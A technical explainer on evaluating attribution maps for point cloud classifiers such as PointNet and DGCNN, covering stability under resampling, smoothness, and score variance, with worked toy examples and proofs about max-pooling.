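# Testing attribution maps for point clouds and other unordered inputs: stability under resampling, smoothness, and variance among unimportant points

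## What is being tested, and where the three requirements come from

An attribution map scores each part of a model's input by how much it mattered to the model's output. The parts are pixels in a photograph and points in a point cloud. A point cloud is an unordered set of points, usually 3D coordinates sampled from an object's surface. The laser scanners on cars and robots produce point clouds. If a neural network classifies a cloud as a cup, the map might give high scores to the points on the handle and low scores to those on the wall.

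People use such maps to find out why a model made a mistake, or whether it relies on the wrong part of an object. This only works if the map is good, and usually nobody has the true scores to compare it with, so researchers check for properties that a good map ought to have. *Fast and Simple Explainability for Point Cloud Networks* (Levi and Gilboa, 2024) names three for point clouds. A map should change little when somebody samples the object slightly differently, it should vary smoothly over the surface, and it should still give points different scores in regions that matter little. Each check involves choices that can decide the result, such as which points to compare, how near counts as near, and how much spread is enough.

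### Point clouds and the networks that classify them

A computer has to store the points in some order, but the order means nothing. If the rows of the file are shuffled, it still describes the same object. In an image, by contrast, a pixel's place in the array is its place in the picture. A cloud of N points has N! possible orderings. For the commonly used 1,024 points, N! has about 2,640 digits, which is far too many orderings for a network to learn from examples that the order is irrelevant.

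A classifier for unordered points needs to be permutation invariant, which means its output must not depend on the order of the points. For three points, f(a, b, c) = f(c, a, b), and the same holds for every other ordering and any number of points. An attribution map needs to be permutation equivariant. It returns one score per point, so reordering the points should reorder the scores in the same way and change nothing else. *Deep Sets* (Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues, 2017) defines both properties.

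In *PointNet*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2016) compared three ways to make a network's output independent of the order of its input points: sorting the points, feeding them in as a sequence that is shuffled during training, and combining them with an operation that ignores order. They chose the third. They argue that no way of sorting points in several dimensions is stable when the points move slightly, since two neighbours on the surface can end up far apart in the list. On the same classification task, the order-free network got 87.1% of shapes right, compared with 78.5% for the sequence network, 45.0% for a plain network given sorted points, and 24.2% for a plain network given unsorted points.

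That design, PointNet, works in three steps:

1. The network applies one function h to each point separately. It turns the point's three coordinates into a list of K numbers, called features.
2. Max-pooling keeps, for each feature, only the largest value found at any point. The largest of 2, 7 and 4 is 7 in whatever order they come, and this is where the invariance comes from.
3. A classifier γ turns the K pooled values into one score per class.

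PointNet's basic form is f(X) = γ(max h(xᵢ)), with the maximum taken over all points i separately for each feature. (The complete PointNet also has two small networks that align the points and their features before pooling.) The survey *Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025) notes that the Deep Sets architecture has the same form but uses a sum instead of a maximum. This difference matters a good deal for attribution because every point adds something to a sum, whereas each max-pooled feature takes its value from a single point and would be the same if most of the others were missing. Many later networks mix the two kinds of pooling, or compute a point's features from its neighbours as well. One of these is DGCNN, which builds a graph of neighbouring points and appears in many published comparisons.

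Much of the evidence on point cloud attribution comes from one dataset, ModelNet40. It holds 12,311 computer-aided design models of man-made objects in 40 classes, split into 9,843 for training and 2,468 for testing. Each model is a mesh, a surface built from flat faces. Qi and colleagues made point clouds from the meshes by drawing 1,024 points uniformly by face area and scaling each cloud into a unit sphere. A tester can return to the mesh and draw a fresh sample of the same object as often as needed. However, the surfaces are complete and have no background behind them, which makes the test easier than real-world conditions. The number of points drawn also affects classification accuracy. Zaheer and colleagues reached about 82% with 100 points per shape and about 90% with 5,000.

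### How points get their scores

Gupta, Watson and Yin (2020), in *3D Point Cloud Feature Explanations Using Gradient-Based Methods*, applied the simplest method used for images, the gradient, to point clouds. If F is the network's score for a class, the gradient ∂F/∂xᵢ is the rate at which F changes as point i moves slightly. Each point has three coordinates and so three rates, which the user has to combine into one score, for instance by taking the length of the vector. On PointNet++, a successor that applies PointNet to nested neighbourhoods, they found high scores at edges and corners and lower ones on flat surfaces. The scores along a flat surface were uneven, and they concluded that the maps were fairly noisy. The gradient also describes only what happens when a point moves slightly, while a user who asks whether a point mattered often wants to know what would happen if it were absent.

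Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input x′ to the real input x, and multiplies by the distance travelled:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

For F(x) = x², with x = 3 and baseline 0, the plain gradient is 6. The average gradient along the path from 0 to 3 is 3, so the attribution is 3 · 3 = 9, which equals F(3) − F(0). This property, that the attributions add up to the difference between the two outputs, is called completeness. A baseline is harder to choose for a point cloud than for a grid of voxels (3D pixels). Gupta and colleagues used an empty grid for voxels, but every point in a cloud must have a position, so a cloud has no equally natural empty baseline.

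LIME perturbs the input many times and fits a simple model to the results, without using gradients. Tan and Kotthaus (2021), in *Surrogate Model-Based Explainability Methods for Point Cloud NNs*, adapted it by grouping the points into clusters, deleting random selections of clusters, and recording the network's score each time. They then fit a linear regression that predicts the score from which clusters were present, giving more weight to versions with fewer deletions. The regression coefficients are the attributions. Because each cluster is kept or deleted as a whole, the method can't distinguish between the points within it. It needs only the model's outputs, so it works on any classifier, but it requires many runs.

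Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PointCloud Saliency Maps*, started from a definition. A point's contribution is the rise in the loss when one deletes it, the loss being a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct class. Deletion is all or nothing, so it has no derivative. They therefore estimated the effect of sliding the point towards the centre of the cloud, on the reasoning that points at the centre carry no information about shape. With rᵢ as the distance of point i from the centre (the median of the coordinates) and L as the loss, the score is

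sᵢ = −(∂L/∂rᵢ) · rᵢ^(1+α)

and they set α to 1. As a check, they made thousands of pairs of clouds, deleting 100 of 1,024 points in one member of the pair and moving the same 100 to the centre in the other. PointNet gave both the same class in more than 95% of pairs.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *InfoCons*, dispute the premise. They put all 1,024 points of a cloud in a single position, and PointNet classified the result as a guitar with 99.2% certainty, so points piled at the centre are not neutral for that network. The two findings are compatible because moving a hundred points leaves 924 on the surface to determine the class. Li and colleagues also observe that the method tends to pick points clustered in the corners of a shape, even for very different networks, and attribute this to the special role of the centre. The formula may add to this tendency because, with α = 1, a point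 twice as far from the centre gets four times the score for the same slope.

In PointNet, a point is critical if it supplies the largest value of at least one feature at the last max-pooling step. Qi and colleagues proved that for a network of this form there are at most K critical points, and that the output stays the same as long as they all remain and no added point exceeds a pooled value. Used as an attribution map, critical points get a value of 1 and all other points get 0. Zheng and colleagues criticized this map for not ranking the points. Li and colleagues object that it ignores the classifier after the pooling step, which may give some features hardly any weight. Levi and Gilboa's Feature Based Interpretability (FBI) score, the pre-pooling norm, adds up the absolute values of a point's features before pooling. It ranks every point but also ignores the classifier.

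### The three requirements

In their conclusion, Levi and Gilboa write that importance measures "should not be sensitive to small sampling perturbations" and need "some local smoothness" together with "sufficient variance also in less important regions". The paper doesn't specify how small the perturbations are, how smooth the measures should be, or how much variance is sufficient.

Levi and Gilboa justify the three requirements with a thought experiment. Suppose the most influential point of a cone is the one at its tip, and it is deleted. The shape is still a cone, so the points right next to the tip must now have the influence that the deleted point had. Their scores should therefore have been nearly the same as its score all along, which is why the scores should be smooth. As more points are deleted, some that had no influence at first will gain it while others never will, so points that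 currently contribute nothing should still vary in score. Scores should also be stable under resampling, because chance determined which of the many possible points near the tip ended up in the cloud. Levi and Gilboa therefore say that their score assesses a point's *potential* to contribute rather than its actual contribution in one particular sample.

The three requirements are reasonable for a map of potential contributions. But someone who wants to know what this network did with this cloud may reasonably want the actual contributions, and a map of those may fail the requirements only because of how the network works. Under max-pooling, the tip point may have supplied a maximum that its neighbour a millimetre away did not, and then the jumpy map is the accurate one.

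Ranking unimportant points also has a practical use. In an earlier paper, *Robustifying Point Cloud Networks by Refocusing*, the same two researchers, Levi and Gilboa (2023), trained and tested a classifier on only the 600 least influential points of each cloud. Its accuracy was 91.0% on clean data and 90.3% on clouds with stray points added. With the 600 most influential points, accuracy was 91.1% on clean data but 43.2% with stray points added, because stray points tend to score high. Selecting the least influential points requires scores that separate them. The score in that paper counted the features for which a point supplies the maximum, so all the points that supply none were tied at zero.

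### Terms that are easy to confuse

Stability means that scores differ little between the maps of different inputs, such as two samples drawn from the same cup, while smoothness means that they differ little between neighbouring points within a single map. A method can have one without the other. If it gives every point on the cup's handle a 1 and every other point a 0 on each new sample, its maps are stable but not smooth where the handle meets the wall. A method whose scores fall off gradually from front to back on one sample and from back to front on the next produces smooth maps but is badly unstable.

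"Variance" causes worse trouble, because statisticians normally want the variance of an estimate to be low, and Levi and Gilboa want variance to be high enough. They mean the spread of scores over the points of one input. For N scores with mean ā it is

variance = (1/N) · Σ(aᵢ − ā)²

so two points with scores of 0.2 and 0.8 have a score variance of 0.09. Multiply every score by 10 and the variance goes up a hundredfold although the ranking is the same, which makes raw variances useless for comparing two methods with different scales.

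People also use "variance" to mean estimation noise, where a method that involves chance gives the same point of the same input a score of 0.1 on one run and 0.3 on the next. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, studied this on tabular data by running each method 50 times per example. They then measured how separate the distributions of two features' scores were, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (fully separate). If the scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, two features whose mean scores lie one standard deviation apart get 0.55, and two that lie four apart get 0.98. Conti and colleagues also call this "stability", although the input never changes. Most of the rival definitions they list compare explanations of similar or perturbed inputs, which is the sense used here for point clouds.

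The noise matters mainly with LIME, whose random deletions can change the map from run to run. A difference between the maps of two samples is hard to interpret without knowing how much maps of the *same* sample differ between runs. Gradients and critical points have no such noise if the network is deterministic.

### What Levi and Gilboa tested

The paper supports the smoothness requirement with a proposition and pictures. The proposition shows that the 0-or-1 map of critical points gets rougher as the sampling gets finer. It proves nothing about the smoothness of the pre-pooling norm, for which the evidence is a set of coloured shapes.

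Levi and Gilboa tested the ranking of points numerically by removing between 10% and 90% of the points, most influential first, from all 2,468 test shapes and measuring how quickly accuracy fell for four networks. This tests the third requirement only indirectly. Once the high-scoring points are gone, the rest of the accuracy curve depends on how the method ordered the low-scoring ones, but the summary figure combines both stages, and they did not compute the spread of scores in the less important regions.

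Stability under resampling comes first in their conclusion, but it has the least evidence of the three requirements. They claim that their score ranks points by meaning whatever the sampling resolution, and support this only with a figure showing a few coloured objects, such as a cup and a monitor. They measured how much a map changes under rotation, so they could have compared maps numerically here too, but they report no number for how much a map changes between two samples.

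### Other lists of what an explanation should be

Tan and Kotthaus wrote in 2021 that no criterion for evaluating explanations was generally accepted, and the lists of proposed criteria still differ. Li and colleagues trace the practice of listing criteria to LIME, whose inventors wanted explanations to be interpretable and faithful, and to Grad-CAM, an image method whose inventors wanted maps to single out the class in question and show fine detail. For point clouds, Li and colleagues ask that the selected points be faithful, meaning they causally influence the prediction, and conceptually coherent, meaning they form a part a person would recognise, such as the pot under a plant.

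Faithfulness is on LIME's list and on that of Li and colleagues, but it is not one of Levi and Gilboa's three requirements. They address it separately with a removal test. Stability, smoothness and variance depend only on the scores. Scoring each point by its distance from the centre of the object could satisfy all three without running the network, so meeting them does not show that a map is faithful.

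Coherence seems related to smoothness but can conflict with it. A recognisable part has an edge, and the scores in a map that follows that edge must change abruptly there. The conflict is clearest in *MiSS* by Xing and Lagniez (2026), who think that maps of individual points are too large for people to take in. They divide the cloud into regions and look for a set of regions that is sufficient and minimal. A set is sufficient if the prediction stays the same, with at least a chosen probability, when all the other regions are replaced with random patches of plausible geometry. It is minimal if no smaller selection from it is sufficient. The resulting map marks each region as in or out. By Levi and Gilboa's standards, such a map is deficient in both smoothness and variance, since its scores jump at the border of every selected region and are the same for all unselected points. Xing and Lagniez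 would presumably reply that a person who wants a short reason for a decision doesn't need a ranking of the irrelevant parts. Smoothness and variance matter to someone who intends to use the full ranking, for example to filter points, but much less to someone who wants to know which part of the object determined the predicted class.

### The order in which to test

The order of the checks matters because they depend on one another. A tester should first run the method twice on the same input, then run it on the same points in a different order. Both checks take little compute and have a known correct result. If the method has no randomness, the scores should agree up to rounding error. For LIME, the difference is the noise level against which to judge later results. The tester should next rotate the object and jitter its points, because each point keeps its identity, so the tester can directly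 compare its scores before and after.

Resampling is harder, since the two clouds share no points and the tester has to decide how to match the points of one to the points of the other. It can also be slow. Levi and Gilboa timed LIME with 128 clusters at 50 seconds per cloud, so ten samples of each ModelNet40 test shape would take about two weeks. Plain gradients on PointNet, at 6 milliseconds per cloud, would take two and a half minutes. It makes sense to test slow methods on a subset of the shapes.

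The tester should measure a map's stability before judging its smoothness or the variance among its low scores. Random scores also vary, so variance among the unimportant points is a good sign only if the same differences appear on a new sample. A constant map is perfectly stable and smooth, so only the variance test detects it.

Removing points in order of their score belongs after all of these checks. It is the first check in the sequence that ties the scores to the model's behaviour, but if the map changes with every sample, a single removal curve describes little beyond one draw of the points. Even a good curve doesn't show whether the map reflects the trained network or just the shape of the object. To find out, the tester has to change the network and see whether the map changes too.

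## How max-pooling produces zeros and jumps, and what scoring before pooling changes

The way a network combines its points limits what its attribution maps can look like, so a tester can predict some results from the architecture alone. If a PointNet processes each point separately and then max-pools, most points in a dense enough cloud must have a gradient of exactly zero, and the 0-or-1 scores of critical points must jump between some neighbours. Gradient maps will therefore do badly on variance among unimportant points, and critical-point maps will do badly on both variance and smoothness, whatever the network has learned. Levi and Gilboa prove both results and propose using the pre-pooling norm to avoid these problems. This works for this simplest kind of network, but the norm measures something different from the gradient and is less dependable once points exchange information.

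### A model small enough to calculate by hand

Six points lie on a line at x = 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The model calculates two features for each point, x² and (1 − x)². Max-pooling keeps the largest value of each feature, and the output is the sum of these two maxima. The first feature is largest at x = 1 and the second at x = 0. Both maxima are 1, so the output is 2.

| x | x² | (1 − x)² | Critical-point score | Size of gradient | Fall in output if deleted | Pre-pooling norm |
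|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.36 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.68 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.52 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.52 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.36 | 1 |

The deletion column shows the effect of removing one point at a time. When the point at 0 is removed, the largest remaining value of (1 − x)² is 0.64, at x = 0.2, so the output falls from 2 to 1.64. The pre-pooling norm, which is the sum of a point's two features, is the only one of the four scores that isn't zero at the four middle points.

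### Why the gradients are zero

Let N be the number of points and F the number of features per point. Write φₖ(j) for feature k of point j, gₖ for the largest value of feature k over all points, and Y for the output. A point's position can affect the output only through the pooled values, so by the chain rule

∂Y/∂xᵢ = Σₖ (∂Y/∂gₖ) · (∂gₖ/∂xᵢ)

Suppose point jₖ supplies the maximum of feature k. A small change in any other point's value of that feature does not change the maximum, so ∂gₖ/∂xᵢ equals ∂φₖ(jₖ)/∂xᵢ. If the network computes each point's features from that point alone, this derivative is zero unless i and jₖ are the same point. Every term of the sum is therefore zero for a point that supplies no maximum. At most F points can supply the maxima of F features, so at least N − F points have zero gradient. This is Proposition 1 of Levi and Gilboa. In the six-point example, at least 6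 − 2 = 4 points must have zero gradient, and exactly four do.

The proof assumes that only one point attains each feature's maximum. Ties do occur, most simply when ReLU, which replaces negative values with 0, outputs 0 for some feature at every point. Such a feature adds nothing to any point's gradient, so the result still holds. The critical-point map, however, depends on how ties are handled. Levi and Gilboa's definition requires a value strictly larger than all the others, so none of the tied points is critical, but a program that looks up the position of the maximum will still return one of them.

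Some other methods also give non-critical points a score of zero. The saliency score of Zheng and colleagues multiplies a gradient by a power of the distance from the centre, so it is zero wherever the gradient is zero. Deleting a single non-critical point also changes nothing, as the table shows. Integrated Gradients can give these points nonzero scores because it collects gradients along a path, and a different point may supply the maximum partway along. LIME can too, because it deletes many points at once and may delete a critical point together with its replacements.

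### How many zeros there are in practice

The bound is useful only when a cloud has many more points than the network has features. *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (2021) describes a PointNet without alignment networks, in which five layers process each point separately before max-pooling. These layers have 64, 64, 64, 128 and 1,024 features. With the usual 1,024 points, N − F is 0, so the proposition guarantees no zeros. It guarantees zeros at half the points in a cloud of 2,048 and at about 80% in a cloud of 5,000.

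Dovrat, Lang and Avidan (2018), in *Learning to Sample*, counted how many points supply a maximum in the common setting, using the basic version of PointNet on the ModelNet40 test set. Chen, Kakillioglu and colleagues (2022), in *Why Discard if You can Recycle?*, did the same for PointNet, DGCNN and PointNet++.

| Network | Items entering the last max-pooling | Average number that supply a maximum | Share |
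|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet (Dovrat and colleagues) | 1,024 | 429 | 42% |
| PointNet (Chen and colleagues) | 1,024 | 336 | 33% |
| DGCNN (Chen and colleagues) | 1,024 | 457 | 45% |
| PointNet++ (Chen and colleagues) | 256 | 184 | 72% |

In PointNet, roughly 60 to 70% of the points contribute nothing to the pooled features, although the bound would allow every point to be critical. The number of critical points varies little between clouds. In Chen and colleagues' PointNet the standard deviation was about 40 points, so a cloud two standard deviations above the average has only about 415 critical points. The two PointNet figures differ by more than that standard deviation, which suggests that the size of the critical set depends on the network's version and training as well as its number of features.

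These sets are also smaller than chance would make them. If each of the 1,024 maxima fell on a random point, about 647 different points would receive at least one. The measured sets are smaller because some points supply several maxima, about three each on average in Chen and colleagues' PointNet. *Local-Area-Learning Network* (2020), which uses critical points as the centres of local areas for further processing, finds them on the wing tips, turbines and fuselage of an aircraft, and rarely in flat areas.

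Chen and colleagues found that more complex shapes have more critical points, so a tester should expect more zeros on a plain box than on a potted plant. They also found that the critical sets were smaller before training, when the weights were still random, so training reduced the number of zeros but did not cause them.

### Why a 0-or-1 map gets rougher with more points

A map has Lipschitz constant L if the scores of any two points differ by at most L times the distance between them. The smallest such L is the steepest slope anywhere in the map, and it is large when the map is rough.

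In Proposition 2, Levi and Gilboa assume that a neighbour graph, which joins each point to its nearest neighbours, is connected and has no edge longer than h. Any path along the graph from a critical point to a non-critical one starts at a score of 1 and ends at 0, so the score changes across some edge. The two points on that edge differ in score by 1 and are at most h apart, so 1 ≤ L · h, which gives L ≥ 1/h.

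The six points are 0.2 apart, so L is at least 5, and the slope between x = 0 and x = 0.2 is exactly 5. If the points are 0.1 apart, L is at least 10. On a surface, the typical spacing is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of points, so four times as many points halve the spacing and double the bound.

Formally, this result also needs N > F, because the proof uses Proposition 1 to show that a non-critical point exists. The measured critical sets show that clouds of 1,024 points have many such points. A more serious limitation is that the walk doesn't depend on max-pooling and works for any map of zeros and ones in which both values occur. A mask that marks the handle of a cup perfectly has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1/h, and so does the map of selected regions that Xing and Lagniez produce. The proposition therefore gives no reason to prefer a clean mask to a scattering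 of isolated points.

The mask and the critical-point map differ in how many jumps they contain. The mask jumps only along the border of the handle, while the critical-point map jumps around every isolated critical point on a flat wall. In Levi and Gilboa's examples, the critical points on the less prominent parts of an object look almost randomly chosen. This is a better argument against the critical-point map than the proposition is, but it rests on a few pictures, and the steepest slope doesn't measure how many jumps a map has.

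Gradients can behave in the same way, although Proposition 2 does not cover them. In the example, the gradient has size 2 at x = 1 and 0 at the next point, however close the two points are.

### Scoring before the pooling step

In the same notation, the pre-pooling norm (FBI score) of point i is

FBI(i) = Σₖ |φₖ(i)|

Once the network has run, this is a single sum per point. Levi and Gilboa report that it takes 0.003 milliseconds per cloud for all four networks they timed.

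Levi and Gilboa had already used the same formula in the August 2023 version of their paper on robustness, then titled *Critical Points ++*, which extended the 0-or-1 map with two scores. The soft score is the sum of absolute features. The discrete score counts maxima, so all non-critical points tie at zero. Because the discrete score takes whole-number values, it also has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1/h unless it is constant.

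An experiment by Dovrat and colleagues shows how well the discrete score ranks points. They shrank clouds by keeping the points that supply the most features, and found that this worked only when they kept a large share of the cloud, as one would expect. Keeping all of the critical points, about 429, leaves the pooled features unchanged. In a smaller cloud, some critical points are dropped, and the points that could replace them are already gone because they score zero.

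Levi and Gilboa recommended the soft score for visualization and also used it to remove stray points, by deleting every point that scores above the cloud's average. In the six-point example, the average norm is 0.73, so this rule would delete the points at 0 and 1, even though they aren't stray and they alone determine the output.

In a PointNet without alignment networks, φₖ(i) depends only on the coordinates of point i. The norm is then a fixed function of position, and sampling only determines where it is evaluated. Suppose a stray point at x = 1.5 is added to the six-point cloud. Its features are 2.25 and 0.25, so its norm is 2.5, the highest in the cloud, and the other six norms are unchanged. In the critical-point map, however, the score of the point at x = 1 drops from 1 to 0 because that point no longer supplies a maximum.

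*Justlookup* (2019) uses the same fact to save time. It stores PointNet's features in lookup tables indexed by position, so a program can read them from the tables instead of running the layers. The method works only for networks that process each point separately, which, according to the paper, excludes DGCNN and SO-Net.

A fixed function also settles part of the smoothness question. If feature k changes by at most Lₖ per unit of distance, then for any two positions x and y

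|FBI(x) − FBI(y)| ≤ (L₁ + … + L_F) · |x − y|

PointNet's point-wise layers consist of linear maps and ReLUs, so each Lₖ is finite and doesn't depend on the number of points. The norm's steepest slope is therefore bounded, while that of the critical-point map grows without limit as the number of points increases. Adding points between 0 and 1 to the six-point example shows this. The new points never exceed the old maxima, so the output remains 2. The last column shows the norm rescaled to run from 0 to 1, like the critical-point scores, to make the comparison fair.

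| Points | Spacing | Points with zero gradient | Steepest slope, critical-point map | Steepest slope, rescaled norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.2 | 4 | 5 | 3.3 |
| 11 | 0.1 | 9 | 10 | 3.6 |
| 101 | 0.01 | 99 | 100 | 4.0 |

With six points, the two maps are about equally rough, and the norm's advantage appears only as the sampling gets finer. The same could be true of a real network. An upper bound on the slope is not useful if it is very high, and Levi and Gilboa do not report its value for a trained PointNet.

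"Fixed function of position" comes with conditions that are easy to break in practice:

- The alignment networks of the complete PointNet take the whole cloud as input. If another sample leads to a different transformation, all the norms can change. Proposition 1 also weakens, because a point that supplies no maximum at the last pooling step may still influence the alignment.
- Batch normalization rescales features. In training mode it uses the average and spread of the current batch, so a point's norm would depend on which other clouds are in the batch. The tester has to switch the network to evaluation mode.
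- The usual preparation centres each cloud and scales it to fit a unit sphere. Both steps depend on which points the sample contains, so the same spot on a cup gets slightly different coordinates in each sample.

If all the conditions hold, a point at given coordinates has the same norm whether it belongs to a cup, a monitor or a chair. The map of any object is therefore the part of a single spatial pattern that lies on the object's surface. This makes the norm stable under resampling, but a user who wants to know why this particular cloud is a cup may find it an odd explanation.

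### Potential and actual contribution

The norm gives the point at x = 0.2 a score of 0.68, although deleting that point alone changes nothing. Levi and Gilboa would say that the score describes the point's potential to contribute. Its actual contribution is zero only because the point at 0 is present. Deleting the point at 0 lowers the output by 0.36 and leaves the point at 0.2 to supply the maximum. Deleting that point as well then lowers the output by another 0.28.

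Repeatedly deleting the current critical points ranks the points by potential: first 0 and 1, then 0.2 and 0.8, then 0.4 and 0.6. Their norms, 1, 0.68 and 0.52, give the same order.

If the model summed the features of all its points instead of taking the maximum, its output would be 4.4, and deleting the point at 0.2 would lower it by 0.68, which is that point's norm. More generally, a point's norm equals its actual contribution in any network that sum-pools non-negative features and weights them all equally in its output. For a max-pooling network, the norm gives what each point would add if no other point could make it redundant.

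Whether potential is worth measuring depends on how much useful information the non-critical points hold. To test this, Chen and colleagues removed every point that supplied a maximum, pooled the remaining points, and classified the shapes again. PointNet's accuracy was 89.64%, compared with 90.12% from the first pooling. They then removed the points that supplied the second round's maxima, and the third round still gave 89.56%. Most of the points in the second and third rounds have a gradient of zero in the original network, yet they are enough to recognize the object. Chen and colleagues also used the discarded features as an additional training signal, which improved every network they tried.

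DGCNN and PointNet++ gave similar results, with losses of at most half a percentage point. These results are weaker evidence because in those networks the features of a discarded point may already contain information from the critical point next to it. In PointNet, one point's information can reach another point's features only through the alignment networks.

Dovrat and colleagues found the same redundancy in a simpler way. A PointNet trained and tested on a random half of each cloud reached 88.2% accuracy, compared with 89.2% for all 1,024 points. A random half contains only about half of the original critical points, so other points must have replaced the missing ones. With a fine-tuned classifier, *Justlookup* came within 2% of PointNet's accuracy using 64 points per cloud.

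Non-critical points in PointNet therefore do have the potential to contribute, which justifies giving them a score but doesn't show that the norm is the right one. The experiments use large groups of points, so they show little about which individual point would take over from which. Levi and Gilboa's evidence for the ranking comes from removing points in order of their scores. For PointNet, the norm did far better on this test than the other methods.

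Because the map measures potential, it no longer describes what happened in this particular run, and the difference can be large. Qi and colleagues passed all the points of a cube with edge length 2 through the network and kept those whose features did not exceed the pooled values of a given object. They call the result the upper-bound shape. Adding any part of it to the cloud leaves the pooled values unchanged. In the six-point example, the upper-bound shape is the whole segment from 0 to 1. Adding a thousand points there would not affect the output, but the norm would give each of them a score of at least 0.5.

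A tester who wants to know why a robot misread a particular scan needs each point's actual contribution, including the zeros. Potential contributions are more useful for choosing which points to keep in a smaller cloud, because deleting points will change which of the remaining ones matter.

### When points exchange information

DGCNN calculates a point's features from its nearest neighbours, and it finds those neighbours again at every layer. So the derivative ∂φₖ(j)/∂xᵢ, which was zero in the proof for any two different points, can be non-zero. A point that supplies no maximum can still influence the output through a neighbour that does. DGCNN also combines max-pooling with mean-pooling, under which every point contributes a little. If the six-point model used averages, the gradients would have sizes 0.33, 0.2, 0.07, 0.07, 0.2 and 0.33, none of them zero.

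DGCNN's gradients should therefore be low in unimportant regions but seldom exactly zero. Levi and Gilboa show an aeroplane that fits this, with gradients at the base of the wing that are zero in PointNet and small in DGCNN. They describe this as a relaxed version of the same trend, and one aeroplane can't establish much more than that. But the critical-point map is no smoother in DGCNN than in PointNet, because a 0-or-1 score jumps however the network computed its features.

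Mixing features between neighbouring points is a disadvantage for the norm, because a point's score then depends on which neighbours were sampled. Suppose the network in the example averages each point's features with those of its two neighbours before pooling. The point at 0.4 then has a norm of (0.68 + 0.52 + 0.52)/3 = 0.573. If a new sample has a point at 0.3 instead of 0.2, the norm at 0.4 becomes (0.58 + 0.52 + 0.52)/3 = 0.540, although the point itself hasn't moved. The change is small here because averaging dampens it. In a trained network with several layers of neighbourhoods, the tester can't work out the size of the change from the architecture and has to measure it.

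PointNet++ selects a limited number of centres, forms a group of nearby points around each, and runs a small PointNet on every group. In the version Chen and colleagues tested, 256 of these groups reach the last max-pooling step. The 72% in the table is therefore a share of groups and can't be compared directly with the shares for the other two networks. A norm calculated just before the last pooling step also gives scores for groups. To get a map of the input points, the tester has to choose a rule for passing each group's score back to its members, and that rule will affect both the map's smoothness and its ties.

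### Features without zeros, and the failure on PointNet++

*InfoCons* reports that 62.30% of feature values are zero in PointNet, 2.31% in PointNet++ and 0.00% in DGCNN. DGCNN's activation function shrinks negative values instead of replacing them with zero, so exact zeros are rare. *InfoCons* also found that Critical Points++ ranks points wrongly on PointNet++.

The number of zeros probably has something to do with this. When most features are zero, a large norm usually means that a point has some strong responses, and strong responses are what max-pooling selects. When every feature is active, many middling values can add up to more than a few large ones. Take three points with three features each:

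- A has features 5, 0 and 0, and a norm of 5.
- B has features 3, 3 and 3, and a norm of 9.
- C has features 0, 4 and 4, and a norm of 8.

The pooled values are 5, 4 and 4, all from A and C. B contributes none of them, yet it has the highest norm. B has the second-highest value in every feature, so it would supply the maximum wherever A or C did if that point were removed. But a ranking that puts B first is wrong about both the current output and the order in which the points would matter.

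Negative values can make the norm a worse guide to what max-pooling selects. A feature of −6 adds 6 to the norm, but max-pooling will almost never select it. An ordinary ReLU before pooling prevents this. DGCNN keeps negative values but shrinks them, which limits the problem.

One possible remedy is to raise each feature to a power p before adding, then take the p-th root of the sum, which gives more weight to large values. With p = 2 the three points score 5, 5.2 and 5.7, and B falls to second place. With p = 3 they score 5, 4.3 and 5.0, and B is last. Levi and Gilboa compared different powers using their removal test. The plain sum was best for PointNet and another classifier, RPC, while DGCNN and a fourth classifier, GDANet, did better with higher powers. They kept the plain sum for simplicity.

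The results for PointNet and DGCNN are what we would expect from the zero counts, but two networks are too few to confirm the explanation. PointNet++ was not among the four networks, so there is no good default for the power when using the norm on it. Given Li and colleagues' finding, anyone who does so should check the ranking against the effect of deleting points before relying on it.

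## Reordering, rotating and jittering the input

Reordering, rotating or jittering a cloud neither adds nor removes points, so each point's new score can be compared with its old one. The three tests differ in how certain the right answer is. If the network's output doesn't depend on the order of the points, reordering must leave each point's score unchanged, and any difference is a fault in the method or the code. The same is true of rotation only if the output doesn't depend on the cloud's orientation, and for most networks it does. Jittering changes the input slightly, so the scores may change too, and researchers disagree about how much they should.

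### Reordering

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, turned the first requirement into a score. Shuffle the rows of a cloud x with a permutation g and compute the map e of the shuffled cloud. Then shuffle the original map in the same way and compare the two:

Equiv(e, x) = average over g of cos(e(g·x), g·e(x))

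Here cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|) is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two maps are equal up to a positive factor. To pass, a method must score 1 on every cloud.

Their point cloud test used 1,000 test clouds from ModelNet40, each with 1,000 points, and a Deep Sets classifier that ends in max-pooling instead of a sum. Because 1,000 points have too many possible orders to test them all, they sampled 50 per cloud. They calculated that the chance of sampling throwing the overall average off by more than 0.02 is below 1 in 10,000.

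They ran the same test on two other kinds of unordered input. One was Mutagenicity, a set of molecules stored as graphs. They used 433 test molecules and a graph network that adds up the atoms' features. Reordering the atoms also means renumbering the bonds. The other was IMDb film reviews, with a bag-of-words model that only counts how often each word occurs. They say they averaged over all orders in every dataset except the point clouds and the molecules, but that can't be right for the reviews, since 128 words have about 10²¹⁵ orders.

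Most attribution methods scored about 1 on the clouds and molecules. Gradient SHAP scored lower on both, and Feature Permutation scored lower on the clouds (it can't run on molecules of different sizes). Both methods use random baselines. Gradient SHAP otherwise resembles Integrated Gradients. Feature Permutation replaces a value with the one in the same place in another, randomly chosen example, so a point that moves to another row of the file gets a different replacement.

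In the six-point example, each point's score is the fall in the output when a baseline value replaces it. With a baseline of 0.5 in every row, the points at 0 and 1 score 0.36 and the others score 0, whatever the order. If the first row of the baseline is 0 instead, the point at 0, which is in that row, is replaced by an identical point and its score drops to 0. Reversing the file moves this point to the last row, where 0.5 replaces it, and it scores 0.36 again. The model's output is 2 in both orders, but the cosine similarity between the two maps is only 0.71.

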